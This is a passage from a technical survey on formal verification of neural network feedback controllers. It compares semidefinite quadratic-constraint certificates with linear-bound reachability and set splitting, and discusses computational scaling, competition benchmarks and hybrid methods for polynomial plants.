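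Ladner and colleagues add that the reference software rounds too, so it does not compute quite the same function as the ideal network that most verifiers analyse. Quadratic-constraint certificates also describe the ideal network. Bounding the difference and including it as a disturbance extends an output certificate to the deployed code. A stability certificate then guarantees only that the state converges to a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where it may keep moving.

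### Choosing a method for a small controller

In the measurements for a loop with two states and a fixed number of steps, linear bounds with splitting took a fraction of a second and gave smaller sets than Reach-SDP on the undivided initial set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* describes a non-uniform splitting scheme that simulates sample trajectories and repeatedly halves the part of the initial set whose enclosure extends farthest beyond them.

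The advantage shrinks as the number of states grows. One pass for the six-state quadrotor, covering two seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds. Dividing every axis into four gives 4,096 parts and raises the time to about seven and a half minutes. Ten states would give about a million parts, which would take 32 hours on one computer at the same speed. The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many at once, but each further state still multiplies their number by four. The time needed to solve a semidefinite program grows only polynomially with the number of states.

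Nonlinear plants favour the other tools again. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition on twelve feedback loops with neural network controllers. In one benchmark, the task is to check whether a car avoids the vehicle braking ahead of it for five seconds. Air drag depends on the square of the speed, and the controller has five layers with 20 neurons each. Another benchmark has a controller with 500 neurons in one layer. The four participating tools enclose the plant's motion with Taylor models, zonotopes or intervals, and none of their descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. The organisers do not rank the tools and warn that the choice of benchmarks may suit some tools better than others.

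A designer can also combine the two approaches. For polynomial plants, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* uses linear bounds for the network and a semidefinite relaxation for the plant's products of states. It introduces a new variable for each product, so $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ becomes $s_1 s_2$ with $s_1 = x_1x_2$ and $s_2 = x_3x_4$. The size of the relaxation's matrix then depends on the plant, not the number of neurons. On an oscillator with a cubic spring, the method computed enclosing sets for six steps, though they were visibly looser than those for linear plants.

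Quadratic constraints have the clearest advantage when the plant is mostly linear, the controller has up to about a hundred neurons, and the proof must cover all future time and an uncertain component. Yin and colleagues' vehicle certificate covers every linear steering error with gain up to 0.1, including errors with memory, in one matrix inequality. A linear verifier that works step by step would have to treat the error signal as a new unknown input at every step, and would lose the limit on its energy over the whole run. The certificate is also compact, and another engineer can check it with one factorisation, whereas a branch-and-bound proof may consist of many thousands of cases, and checking it usually means running the verifier again.
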